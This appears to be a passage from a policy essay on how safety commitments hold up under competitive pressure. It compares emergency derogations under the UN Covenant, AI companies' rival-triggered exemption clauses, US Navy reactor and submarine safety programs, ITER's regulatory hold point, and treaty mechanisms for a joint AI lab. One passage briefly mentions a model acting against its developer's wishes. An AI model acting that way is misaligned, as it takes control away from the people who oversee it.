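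A committee of 18 independent experts can question a government's claim that it faces an emergency. In 1976 Uruguay's military government stripped many politicians of their political rights for fifteen years. When some of them complained to the committee, the government answered that everyone knew there was an emergency. The committee found in 1981 that a government can't escape its duties just by invoking exceptional circumstances, and that Uruguay hadn't explained why peace and order required a ban on all political dissent for so long. The committee's findings don't bind a government as a court's judgment would, and individuals can complain only about states that have accepted the procedure.

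*Emergency and Escape* (Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss, 2011) examines derogations from the Covenant and two regional treaties between 1976 and 2007. It finds that stable democracies and countries with strong courts were more likely to file notices, and that a few countries did so repeatedly. It concludes that governments derogate to gain time from voters, judges and interest groups at home, while signalling that the suspension is lawful and temporary. Governments that don't answer to courts or voters have less reason to file a notice. During the Covid-19 pandemic, roughly two dozen parties notified the UN under Article 4, although many more had declared emergencies.

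Eric Neumayer (2013), in *Do Governments Mean Business When They Derogate?*, compared abuses during notified emergencies with abuses at other times. Autocracies violated rights more during these emergencies, including rights that the Covenant never lets them suspend, while democracies as a group did not. This is only a correlation, since the crisis that leads a government to derogate may also lead it to commit abuses. It suggests that the Covenant's list of rights that can't be suspended restrains governments that already answer to courts and voters much more than it restrains others.

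The notice goes to all the other parties to the Covenant, most of which have no part in the emergency. In a joint lab, every member would face the same rival, so a member giving notice that it wanted a shorter test would be telling governments that wanted one too.

### OpenAI's clause and the floor that moves

AI companies have written exemption clauses that a rival's behaviour can trigger. A company that writes its own safety policy also decides whether the clause has been triggered and can rewrite the policy later, without any outsider's agreement. The members of a joint lab could do the same whenever they all agreed.

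OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities that could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI research needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. The section "Marginal risk" allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

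OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival raises the danger whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much good OpenAI's own safeguards can do. This makes sense for some threats, because a terrorist who can get help from one unprotected model gains little from a second. It makes less sense for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, since another company's badly controlled model doesn't make OpenAI's own any safer.

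Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose an unprotected model creates a 5% yearly chance of severe harm, and each further company that lowers its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each company could honestly describe its own addition as too small to matter, but six of them together would raise the chance to 8%.

In the framework, OpenAI describes its last condition as a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Two companies that both had this clause couldn't undercut each other, because each would have to stay more protective than the other. But a third company without the clause could lead both to lower their safeguards almost to its own level.

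OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a narrower condition than the framework it announces. In the announcement, the condition is that another developer "releases" a high-risk system, while in the framework it is enough to develop one. The difference matters because outsiders can test a released model, but they would have to learn about an unreleased one from leaks, spies or the rival itself. Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders, also takes into account the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and this requires no public acknowledgement.

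The advisory group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members and makes the final decision, and the framework says the group can't "filibuster". A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, examined what the text requires, encourages and merely allows, and concluded that it lets the chief executive release even very dangerous models. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version better organised than the old one but said it "isn't much of a commitment", since OpenAI did not specify how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked. According to Fortune (2025), critics of the update also singled out the rival clause.

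OpenAI can follow a strict rule without using its exemption. In September 2026 it rated its model Astra Critical for hacking, the first model at that level, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the release. That page still links to the April 2025 framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that a new version was on the way. Whether that version keeps the rival clause will be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than its record so far.

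### How Anthropic's pause became conditional

The clause in Anthropic's policy grew over three years. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A footnote in the 2023 version allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Under a wider footnote in the October 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk.

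In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved its provisions on competitors from footnotes to an appendix, "Commitments Related to Competitors". Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. So the condition that releases Anthropic from a pause has changed from a looming catastrophe, to a rival without safeguards, to a rival that is close behind. Each condition is easier to meet than the one before, and even a careful rival can meet the last. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, most recently in July 2026, and still lists the appendix.

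Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that the danger depends on what all the leading developers do, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible companies would take the lead. An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

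Some readers think Anthropic is describing its old promise too loosely. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant conceded that early writing about such policies had discussed escape clauses, but thought it would be odd to read a promise to delay "if needed" as one that lapsed when other companies didn't delay. The footnotes support Anthropic's point that some exemption always existed, but not the idea that a close competitor was enough to trigger it.

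*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, criticizes Anthropic's hope of pushing other companies to adopt careful practices by showing that they are possible. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is also racing toward very powerful AI, which pushes the others to race, and that even its best practices fall far short. He adds that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, the lead Anthropic wants to protect matters less than the company thinks.

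Anthropic can still slow down when it chooses to. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off the start of training its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for AI research. Amodei described the six-week delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger, and acknowledged that the delays were costly. This is evidence against the view that competition makes any pause impossible, although Anthropic set the date and length itself and could have chosen not to delay.

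OpenAI has called for common limits on how far AI can exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards required before each new threshold. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that one aim is to keep careful companies from being put at a commercial disadvantage. A rule that binds every developer would remove the reason for an exemption that a rival can trigger, but a joint lab's treaty can't provide such a rule because the rival hasn't signed it.

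### DeepSeek's relative levels

DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for letting anyone download its models, published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The policy has no exemption clause, but the strictness of its test depends on rivals from the start.

According to Inc. Russia, DeepSeek assigns each model one of three levels separately for hacking, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the best open models is at level 1, and DeepSeek can release it after the standard checks. A model that matches or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones is at level 2, and its release also requires a fuller assessment and the approval of an internal ethics committee. A model that matches or beats the best closed models in any one area is at level 3. DeepSeek won't publish the weights of such a model unless it can document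 a margin of safety, and may delay it, replace it or limit its abilities. DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer the model through its own website.

The comparison is reasonable. If criminals can already download a stronger model, a weaker one adds little risk, and DeepSeek fairly compares level 1 with other open models. It also tests models with its online filters switched off, because people who download a model can run it without them, as Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains.

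A model's level falls as other models improve, even if it doesn't change. Epoch AI puts the average gap between open and closed models at about four months. Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model today that equals the best closed system, which puts it at level 3. In about four months, if the gap holds, another open model will equal it and the best closed systems will have moved ahead. DeepSeek's model will then be at level 2, and soon afterwards at level 1. Nobody has to declare an emergency or admit that the company has relaxed anything. If a careless company releases a dangerous open model, the test immediately gets easier for every weaker model.

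For level 3, much depends on how DeepSeek measures the margin of safety. Its red lines are based mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, and the company documents the margin internally. The policy is still a step toward caution. As recently as July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that openness was an unshakable principle, even for the strongest models, according to the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой*.

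### Who declares, on what evidence, for how long

| Rule | Who declares the condition | On what evidence | For how long | What stays untouchable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act, 7(j) | Defence secretary | Own finding | No limit | Nothing listed |
| Clean Air Act, 112(i)(4) | President | Own finding on technology and security | Two years, renewable | Nothing listed |
| "Paramount interest" clauses | President | Own finding | One year, renewable | Rules for private plants |
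| Covenant, Article 4 | The government concerned | Proclaimed emergency, open to later review | As long as strictly required | Seven articles |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Chief executive, whom the board can reverse | Own confirmation of the rival's conduct | No limit | Safeguards above the rival's |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Anthropic | Own view of its lead | While it lacks a significant lead | No fixed pause |
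| DeepSeek, 2026 | DeepSeek | Own comparison with rivals' models | While rivals stay ahead | Standard checks |

In every row, the party that wants the exemption also declares that its condition has been met. That is tolerable when somebody else loses by it and can object, as Congress, the courts or voters sometimes do. In a joint lab where all the members want speed, moving the declaration from one member to a council vote would change little.

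Requiring evidence is a stronger check if the evidence has to come from outside the group. The announcement in the ninety-day example would not meet OpenAI's standard, because a press release doesn't confirm what safeguards a model has. But if the council could confirm the rival's conduct using intelligence from its own members, it would probably do so within days.

Time limits on an exemption force members to decide again, and they may decide differently if the rival has had a setback. The limits do little if the members all still want the exemption, as the yearly renewals for Groom Lake show.

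The last column shows the clearest difference between the Covenant and the companies' policies. The Covenant bans torture even when a neighbouring state tortures people, whereas OpenAI's minimum depends on the rival's. If a joint lab copied OpenAI's wording and the rival tested its models for thirty days, the lab could cut its ninety-day test to thirty-one days and still be more careful than the rival.

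Even a fixed list needs someone to enforce it in time. The Uruguayan politicians waited until 1981 for an answer about a 1976 ban. If a joint lab released a model's weights under an exemption that turned out to be unlawful, people would copy them long before any committee met.

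## Safety authorities that kept their power under schedule pressure

The Uruguayan politicians waited five years for a ruling because the committee could act only after their government had acted. At a hold point, work can't continue without permission, so any delay falls on whoever wants to go ahead. Three programs have worked under rules like this for many years, even though people around them wanted speed: the US Navy's reactors, the safety certification of US submarines, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven members are building together in southern France.

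### One office for the Navy's reactors

Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, began developing submarine reactors in the late 1940s. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, and his office, Naval Reactors, was responsible for each reactor from design to disposal. Its staff chose the materials, supervised the builders, examined the operators and decided whether a reactor was safe to run. Rickover thought combining these duties was a strength, because nobody in his program could blame another office for an accident. The AEC's critics saw the same mixture of promotion and oversight as the agency's main weakness.

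Hyman Rickover, who led the U.S. Navy's nuclear propulsion program, was in a hurry, but he would stop work when evidence of safety was missing. In September 1954, when the first nuclear submarine, USS Nautilus, was nearly ready, a small steam pipe burst at the dock. The shipyard had installed weaker pipe than the designers had specified. Because the yard couldn't tell from its records where else it had done so, Rickover made it replace all the suspect pipe. Nautilus went to sea the following January.

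Naval Reactors reports more than 7,000 years of combined reactor operation without a reactor accident. The record is self-reported and much of the detail is secret, though a large release of radioactivity in a port would be hard to hide. Two comparisons suggest the record isn't just luck. In January 1961, a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators. That July, the Soviet submarine K-19, which its designers had rushed to catch up with the Americans, lost its reactor coolant. Eight of its crew died of radiation exposure within weeks.

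Critics have answered that Rickover's personal authority produced this record and that no statute could reproduce it. They have a point about the first three decades. Until 1982 the office's authority rested mainly on agreements between the Navy and the AEC and its successors, and on Rickover's friends in Congress. When Navy boards passed him over for promotion, senators held up other officers' promotions until the Navy gave way. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who led the Navy in the early 1970s, complained in his memoirs that Rickover went around his superiors to Congress. Nobody was in a good position to correct Rickover if he was wrong.

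Rickover retired at 82 on 31 January 1982, after the Reagan administration declined to extend his service. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which turned much of Rickover's position into rules. Under the order (Reagan Library, 1982), one person heads the program in both the Navy and the Energy Department, must have a technical background in naval reactors, and takes office with the president's approval for eight years. The two departments' secretaries can end or extend the term, but only "with mutual concurrence". The next president can revoke an executive order, so Congress wrote into an October 1984 law that the order's provisions "shall remain in force until changed by law" (U.S. Code, 2012). In December 2025 Congress moved that sentence to a different part of the code without changing its wording (U.S. Code, *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, 2025).

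The arrangement protects the director if only one department wants to hurry. It offers less protection if both do, and both secretaries serve the same president. Still, four of the six directors who have left office since Rickover served about eight years, and the safety record has continued under all of them. That is fairly good evidence against the critics, although Rickover's successors inherited staff he had picked and trained. A founding treaty could copy the eight-year term but not the trust that the office built with members of Congress over thirty years.

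### Thresher and the rule on evidence

The nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank in April 1963 during deep-diving tests 220 miles off Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. A pipe carrying seawater probably failed and flooded the engine room, according to an article by NAVSEA, the Navy command that designs and maintains ships.

The Navy had a warning before Thresher sank. The submarine had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last refit, the shipyard tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests not delay the ship. About 14% were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, more than 400 were bad, but the yard did not test the rest. A joint lab could repeat this mistake by cutting a ninety-day test to thirty days, finding faults, and releasing the model anyway.

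The cause of Thresher's sinking is still disputed. Bruce Rule, a retired Navy acoustics analyst, argued that it began with an electrical failure that stopped the reactor's cooling pumps, causing the reactor to shut down and leaving the submarine without enough power to rise. U.S. Naval Institute's *What Did Thresher Disaster Court Inquiry Find* reports that Rickover had agreed to run those pumps at high speed during deep dives, which allowed more speed but needed more electrical power. Rickover also told the inquiry that every aspect of the submarine's original 1961 deep-dive procedure was unsafe, and that he had made the Navy take more time over it. If Rule was right, a reactor shutdown helped sink Thresher, and an accident-free reactor record doesn't reflect that.

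The Navy responded in December 1963 with the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE. It covers only the parts that keep the sea out and those that bring a flooding submarine back to the surface. The Navy requires objective quality evidence for these parts, meaning a record of a measurement, test or observation that others can verify. An experienced welder's confidence in a joint isn't enough. If the record is missing, the yard has to test the part again or replace it, even if the part is probably sound. The part is rejected by default, so nobody has to stand up to schedule pressure to reject it.

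Three offices share the decisions. A program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, a technical authority sets the requirements, and a safety office audits the work. The manager can choose among solutions that the technical authority accepts but can't approve a departure from the rules on their own. Sullivan, who held that technical authority, described the program to Congress in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003).

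No SUBSAFE-certified submarine has ever sunk. The Navy often compares this record with the sixteen submarines it lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, but most of those sank before the end of the Second World War, when submarines were much cruder. A fairer comparison is with 1946 to 1963, when the Navy lost three. One caught fire after a battery explosion and another sank after a collision, and SUBSAFE addresses neither cause directly. Only Thresher was the kind of loss the program is meant to prevent, so the program's clean record is encouraging but doesn't show how many submarines it has saved. Better evidence comes from USS San Francisco, which hit an undersea mountain at high speed in 2005. One sailor died, but the damaged submarine surfaced and reached port under its own power.

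The rule on evidence works only if the records are accurate. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for Navy submarines, so the records showed the steel to be stronger than it was. None of the submarines sank, but the Navy paid for extra inspections and maintenance. A joint lab's safety authority would face the same danger if it accepted test results from the engineers who built the model and never repeated the tests.

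People also forget why a rule exists. According to NAVSEA, a speaker told a Navy audience, "So you get complacent and guess what happens? You get another tragedy." The Navy still teaches people who work under the program about the loss of Thresher in 1963, which happened before most of them were born.

### Scorpion, and work put off for the fleet

In 1967 the Navy gave USS Scorpion a shortened refit and put off much of its SUBSAFE work. The submarine had joined the fleet in 1960, so it needed extra work to meet the new standard. Such work had stretched refits from months to years, and the Navy was short of attack submarines to follow the Soviet fleet. Scorpion had to stay shallower than its design allowed until the deferred work was done.

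The submarine Scorpion sank southwest of the Azores in May 1968, on its way home from the Mediterranean, and all 99 men aboard died. Searchers found the wreck that October, about 3,000 metres down. A Navy court of inquiry couldn't establish the cause with certainty. John Craven, a Navy scientist who helped find the wreck, thought one of the submarine's own torpedoes had exploded. Navy engineers who later studied the wreckage thought a battery explosion was more likely. Other writers have blamed flooding, and some have blamed a Soviet attack, though there is little evidence of an attack.

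The Navy holds that SUBSAFE work would not have prevented the loss of Scorpion. If a torpedo or a battery exploded, the Navy is probably right. If the submarine flooded, the postponed work might have mattered, because it included improvements to the system for surfacing in an emergency. We therefore can't conclude that deferring the work killed anyone, but the case does show that, four years after Thresher, the Navy could defer the work without abolishing the program or lowering its standard.

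The depth limit made the deferral less reckless. A submarine without the certificate could not dive as deep, so its commanders had a lasting reason to want the work done. A joint lab could similarly limit a model that has had only thirty days of testing to a few users inside the lab until it has finished the other sixty. In a race, though, the members would most want the full release, which such a limit would delay.

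### Seven members and a French hold point

ITER is the closest existing thing to a joint AI lab. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the US are building one machine to show that fusing hydrogen nuclei can produce useful energy. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the others 9.1%, mostly by supplying parts, according to ITER's annual nuclear safety report (2026). Article 14 of their agreement requires ITER to observe French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing. The members therefore have no safety authority of their own that could refuse a licence. That power belongs to France's nuclear regulator (ASN until 2025, now ASNR), which answers to French law.

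In November 2013 ASN set a hold point on the reactor's assembly. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* reports that ITER may not weld the first two sectors of the vacuum vessel together without ASN's agreement, because that step is considered irreversible. The vessel, a doughnut-shaped steel chamber made of nine sectors, will hold the hot fuel and form the first barrier around radioactive material.

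ITER asked for permission in February 2021 and expected to receive it a year later. ASN refused on 25 January 2022, giving seven grounds in its letter, *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). ITER planned to produce more neutrons over the machine's life than the design allowed for. Its maps of expected radiation didn't show that workers would be safe. The shielding design was unfinished, and ITER had itself reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release.

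Two further grounds concerned the concrete slab under the reactor. More shielding means more weight, and ITER's model of the building did not account for the latest weights or for the slab having come away from some of its earthquake bearings. The model also left out the most extreme earthquake. The last ground was that the first two sectors had the wrong dimensions, so nobody could be sure that the planned welds, or the checks on them, would work.

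ASN asked ITER to finish the design, review it thoroughly with outside help, and then submit a complete new file. Meanwhile, it urged ITER not to make any hard-to-reverse changes to the faulty sectors.

ITER's management described the refusal more mildly. In *Tokamak assembly hold point*, Perrier (2022), the head of ITER's safety department, wrote that ASN had requested "some further clarifications" and that hold points were a usual part of licensing. He discussed the slab, the radiation maps and the welding, but not the design review. ITER hoped to supply the main answers by the middle of 2022 without delaying assembly. An outsider who read only his account would have expected a short pause.

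Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reported that the sectors were damaged on the way from South Korea. ITER's safety report instead attributes the damage to distortion from welding at the factory.

ITER lowered the first module, which combines one sector with its magnets and heat shield, into the reactor pit in May 2022. The hold point covered only the welding, so ITER was allowed to do this. Later that year, ITER announced that corrosion had cracked cooling pipes on the heat shields. Pietro Barabaschi, its new director-general, had considered repairing the sector in the pit, but the cracked pipes ruled that out. "We have no other solution but to remove it," he said, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak*. ITER took the module out in 2023.

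So the dispute faded because ITER found its own reason to stop. The hold may have delayed the project only a little. In February 2022 the second module was still months from ready, so ITER probably couldn't have started welding before it had to deal with the cracks. We therefore don't know whether the members would have tolerated the refusal if nothing else had been holding up the work.

The members have since wanted both speed and good relations with the regulator, ASNR. In June 2025 they welcomed ITER's success in speeding up assembly and its dealings with ASNR (ITER (2025)). That November, all seven signed a new safety policy. Under a revised plan of 2024, ITER replaced beryllium, a toxic metal, with tungsten on the reactor's inner wall, and it now proposes to prove the machine's safety in stages. ASNR's report on 2025 explains that ITER had found it difficult to make a conclusive case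 for the whole life of the project at once. Proving safety in stages resembles the AEC's postponement of the evidence on the Fermi reactor, but ITER would begin with a non-nuclear phase using ordinary hydrogen, so an early mistake would do much less harm.

ASNR has also granted, with conditions, a change the members wanted. In March 2025, ITER asked to exempt the vessel from the rules for pressure equipment, which regulators had developed for fission reactors, where pressure is the main load. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) accepted in April 2026 that magnetic forces matter far more in ITER's vessel. An independent body must check the manufacture and installation of the parts that matter for safety. ITER must define which flaws it will accept in the welds between sectors, and include its list of safety requirements for the vessel in its file for the hold point.

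The council welcomed the decision in June because it saves time and money while keeping the quality goals, according to an ITER press release (2026). The decision seems to have relaxed a rule that fitted badly. More importantly, the regulator made it, after its own experts had reviewed the file and the public had had two weeks to comment. Under the exemption clauses in US environmental law and in AI companies' policies, by contrast, the party that wants the exemption declares that its condition has been met.

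The hold on welding has now lasted almost five years. In its report on 2025, ASNR says that assembly of the vessel may begin only with its authorisation, and that ITER planned to apply in 2026. It also criticises ITER for paying too little attention to the effects of its many design changes. Meanwhile, ITER lowered the seventh of nine modules into the pit on 25 and 26 November, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027.

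Each module ITER installs makes it harder for ASNR to refuse approval. ITER could remove the module it installed in 2022 because it was the only one in place, but taking one out of a nearly complete ring would be much harder. Justice Douglas described this momentum in the Fermi case. ASNR kept its legal power to refuse, but the project advanced up to the step that needs ASNR's approval.

### Which differences matter

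| Case | Overseer outside the project | Evidence before the step | Fixed terms | Earlier accident or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval Reactors | Partly: two departments | Yes | Eight years, since 1982 | None of its own |
| SUBSAFE | No, all inside the Navy | Yes, unless deferred | No | Thresher, 1963 |
| French regulator and ITER | Yes | Yes | Six years | None at ITER |
| Fermi reactor, 1956 | Partly: the AEC, which also promoted it | Postponed until operation | Five years | EBR-I, 1955 |
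| Windscale, 1957 | No | No | No | Energy release, 1952 |

Fixed terms don't distinguish the successes from the failures. The AEC's commissioners had fixed terms and still approved the Fermi reactor, and Hanson's fixed term at the NRC didn't stop President Trump from dismissing him. Fixed terms probably help an official who already has the power to refuse. A past accident isn't enough either. Windscale's managers kept lengthening the interval between anneals even after they saw the graphite release its energy without warning in 1952. The loss of the submarine Thresher changed the Navy because the Navy wrote a rule soon afterward.

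An outside overseer seems more valuable than an internal one, but SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety program, has done well without one. The Navy loses its own crews when a submarine sinks, so the people who want speed also suffer from haste. It also needs foreign ports to admit its nuclear ships, which gives it another reason to be careful. A joint lab's members would bear only a small share of the harm from a bad release, so they need an outside overseer more than the Navy does. France, which hosts ITER and regulates its nuclear safety, isn't a perfect overseer. In 2025 its government merged the nuclear regulator, ASN, with the institute that supplied ASN's technical expertise, partly to speed up the licensing of new French power reactors. Critics feared that the merger would weaken independent advice.

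The clearest common feature is that the required evidence must exist before the next step can be taken. The FDA's two-month rule for vaccines worked this way in 2020. Such a rule helps against unanimous pressure because a missing measurement stays missing even if a rival's announcement makes every member want a shorter test. The members would have to change the rule or defer it, as the Navy did for Scorpion, and either is easier to notice than a reviewer becoming less doubtful.

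These cases also come from a biased search. Investigators looking for good examples pick organisations with good records. In 2003, for example, the board that studied the loss of the space shuttle Columbia held up Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models for NASA. Suppose thirty safety offices each had a one in ten chance of lasting forty years without a disaster, whatever their rules. About three would last, and investigators would study their rules. Offices that resisted a schedule and lost their staff or their mandate are harder to find. Comparing programs in the same rivalry, such as the American and Soviet submarine programs of 1961, reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, because the two navies differed in many other ways.

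ITER's members also have much less to fear from a competitor. They include the US and China, which have two of the strongest fusion programs outside ITER. ITER gives private fusion companies access to its simulation programs and design handbook, and almost 350 people came to its workshop for them in April 2025. A joint lab that feared a rival program would be unlikely to share its methods this way. ITER is therefore good evidence that seven governments, including rivals, will accept a foreign regulator's refusal for years, but weak evidence that they would do so in a race. A somewhat harder test may come soon, if ITER has all nine modules in the pit and ASNR still finds the file incomplete.

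## What a founding treaty can hold against all its members

ITER must obey the French regulator because its seven members wrote that duty into their agreement, and they could remove it if they all agreed. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the general rules for making and changing treaties, allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement (Article 39) and to end it at any time if they all consent (Article 54). The members of a joint lab could likewise write into the founding treaty that nobody may ever shorten the ninety-day test, and then agree to delete that sentence a year later.

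The US signed the convention but never ratified it. This matters little, even for a lab in which the US holds most of the votes, because American officials follow most of its rules anyway. When officials sent the convention to senators in 1971, they called it "the authoritative guide to current treaty law and practice" (US Senate, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*).

States may sometimes change a treaty without a formal document, by spoken agreement or by how they all behave. The International Law Commission accepted this in its commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which it wrote for the UN in 1966 and which became the basis for the convention. Governments dropped the draft article on change by behaviour, and lawyers have since become more cautious about the idea. According to the conclusions annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent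 practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), amending a treaty by practice "has not been generally recognized". Under Article 31(3)(b), practice can still settle what a vague term means, and a government's silence can count as agreement if it had reason to speak up.

Suppose the founding treaty requires "adequate" testing, and the members accept thirty days for three models in a row without protest. A lawyer could credibly argue that thirty days is adequate. If the treaty instead required ninety days, the members would have to amend it or openly break it to test for only thirty.

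A few rules, such as the bans on genocide and slavery, bind all states even when they agree to drop them. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty that conflicts with such a rule. No rule about testing AI models is close to having that status.

### A right that belongs to an outsider

The convention does offer one way to bind all the parties. Under Article 36, they can give a right to a state outside the treaty. Under Article 37(2), they may not revoke or change that right without that state's consent if it is clear that they meant it to be irrevocable.

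The last condition came from a compromise. In 1964 the International Law Commission proposed to protect every such right unless the treaty showed that the parties meant it to be revocable. Some governments complained that this gave non-members a veto over amendments, so in 1966 the commission reversed the presumption. It added that irrevocability would normally appear from the wording or nature of the clause, or from an understanding with the non-member. Its members also agreed unanimously that the parties may withdraw the offer until the non-member has shown that it accepts. Founders who want the right to last should therefore call it "irrevocable" in the treaty and have the non-member accept in writing the same day.

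The non-member should also be a state. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986) contains similar rules for organisations but is not in force, so a right given to a UN agency would have a weaker legal basis.

The best-known case on this question concerns farmland around Geneva. After the Napoleonic wars, several treaties kept French customs posts away from some French districts so that Geneva could trade freely with them. In an article of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, France and its allies declared these arrangements out of date. Switzerland wasn't a party to the treaty and had accepted the article only with reservations, but France moved its customs posts to the border in 1923 anyway. In 1932 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that the article bound Switzerland only as far as Switzerland had accepted it, and ordered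 France to move the posts back. The court also found that states can give an actual right to a state outside their treaty, although nobody should lightly presume that they have. Three judges disagreed with that finding.

More than two dozen states could not sign away Switzerland's position without its consent, but Switzerland waited about ten years for the result. If a lab released a model's weights in breach of a non-member's right, the release could not be undone. The non-member therefore needs control over something the lab must have before it can act. Under Forethought's plan, nobody could unlock the founders' encrypted shares of the weights unless two thirds of the founders agreed. If unlocking them also required a part held by a non-member, the lab could not release the weights without that country's cooperation. Forethought qualifies its plan with "if technically feasible", and the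 scheme fails if the lab keeps a spare copy of the weights.

### Why governments would bind themselves

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but the planner will want to drop it later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), gave the example of a government that doesn't want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't build dams to protect them. But people know the government will build the dams once enough houses are there, so they build the houses. The government would do better if it were unable to build the dams.

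If a joint lab's members always shorten testing when a rival announces a stronger model, the rival can get the lab to test less just by making an announcement. Governments outside the lab will also learn to trust its approvals less during a race. A testing rule that the members couldn't change would prevent both problems. These are reasons for such a rule even if the ministers stay calm.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story of Ulysses to discuss people who expect to lose their calm. Ulysses knew the Sirens' song would make him steer onto the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. This worked because the sailors had wax in their ears and couldn't hear the song. In a joint lab, every member feels the pressure from the rival, so someone else, such as a national court, a host country's regulator or a non-member, has to hold them to the treaty.

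Elster later had doubts about applying this idea to constitutions. He argued in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that the people who write constitutions usually want to bind others, such as their opponents or successors. A joint lab's treaty would also bind successors, since most of the ministers who signed it would have left office by the time a rival pulled ahead.

Binding is also not always worth it. With the figures from the break-even formula, the risk of catastrophe is 6% if the lab releases now, 2% if it finishes testing first, and 10% if the rival releases first. Suppose the members expect ten alarms over the lab's life, and in two of them the rival really would release first if the lab waited. The average risk per alarm is 3.6% if the lab always waits and 6% if it always hurries. It would be 2.8% if the members could recognise the two real alarms and hurry only for those.

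Perfect judgement would beat a fixed rule by 0.8 points. But the fixed rule is safer if the members would also hurry for more than a quarter of the false alarms. If half the alarms were real, waiting every time would be no safer than hurrying every time, and the members should keep their discretion. The members can't know in advance how many alarms will be false.

### What it takes to undo each safeguard

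The simplest safeguard to write is a duty to publish reasons and wait. The treaty could delay any override until ninety days after the members publish their reasons, together with the safety authority's reply. Even a unanimous vote could not shorten the wait without a treaty amendment. During the wait, scientists and opposition parties could answer the members' case in public.

But governments can amend a treaty quickly. On 27 November 2006 the court of the East African Community, a bloc that then consisted of Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania, stopped Kenya's chosen candidates from taking their seats in the regional assembly. Kenya wanted to abolish the court. The other two refused, but all three agreed to add new grounds for removing judges and a two-month deadline for filing private complaints. Their presidents endorsed the changes on 14 December, seventeen days after the ruling, and the changes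 took effect the next year. In 2008 the court found that the governments had wrongly kept the public out of the process, but it left the changes in place.

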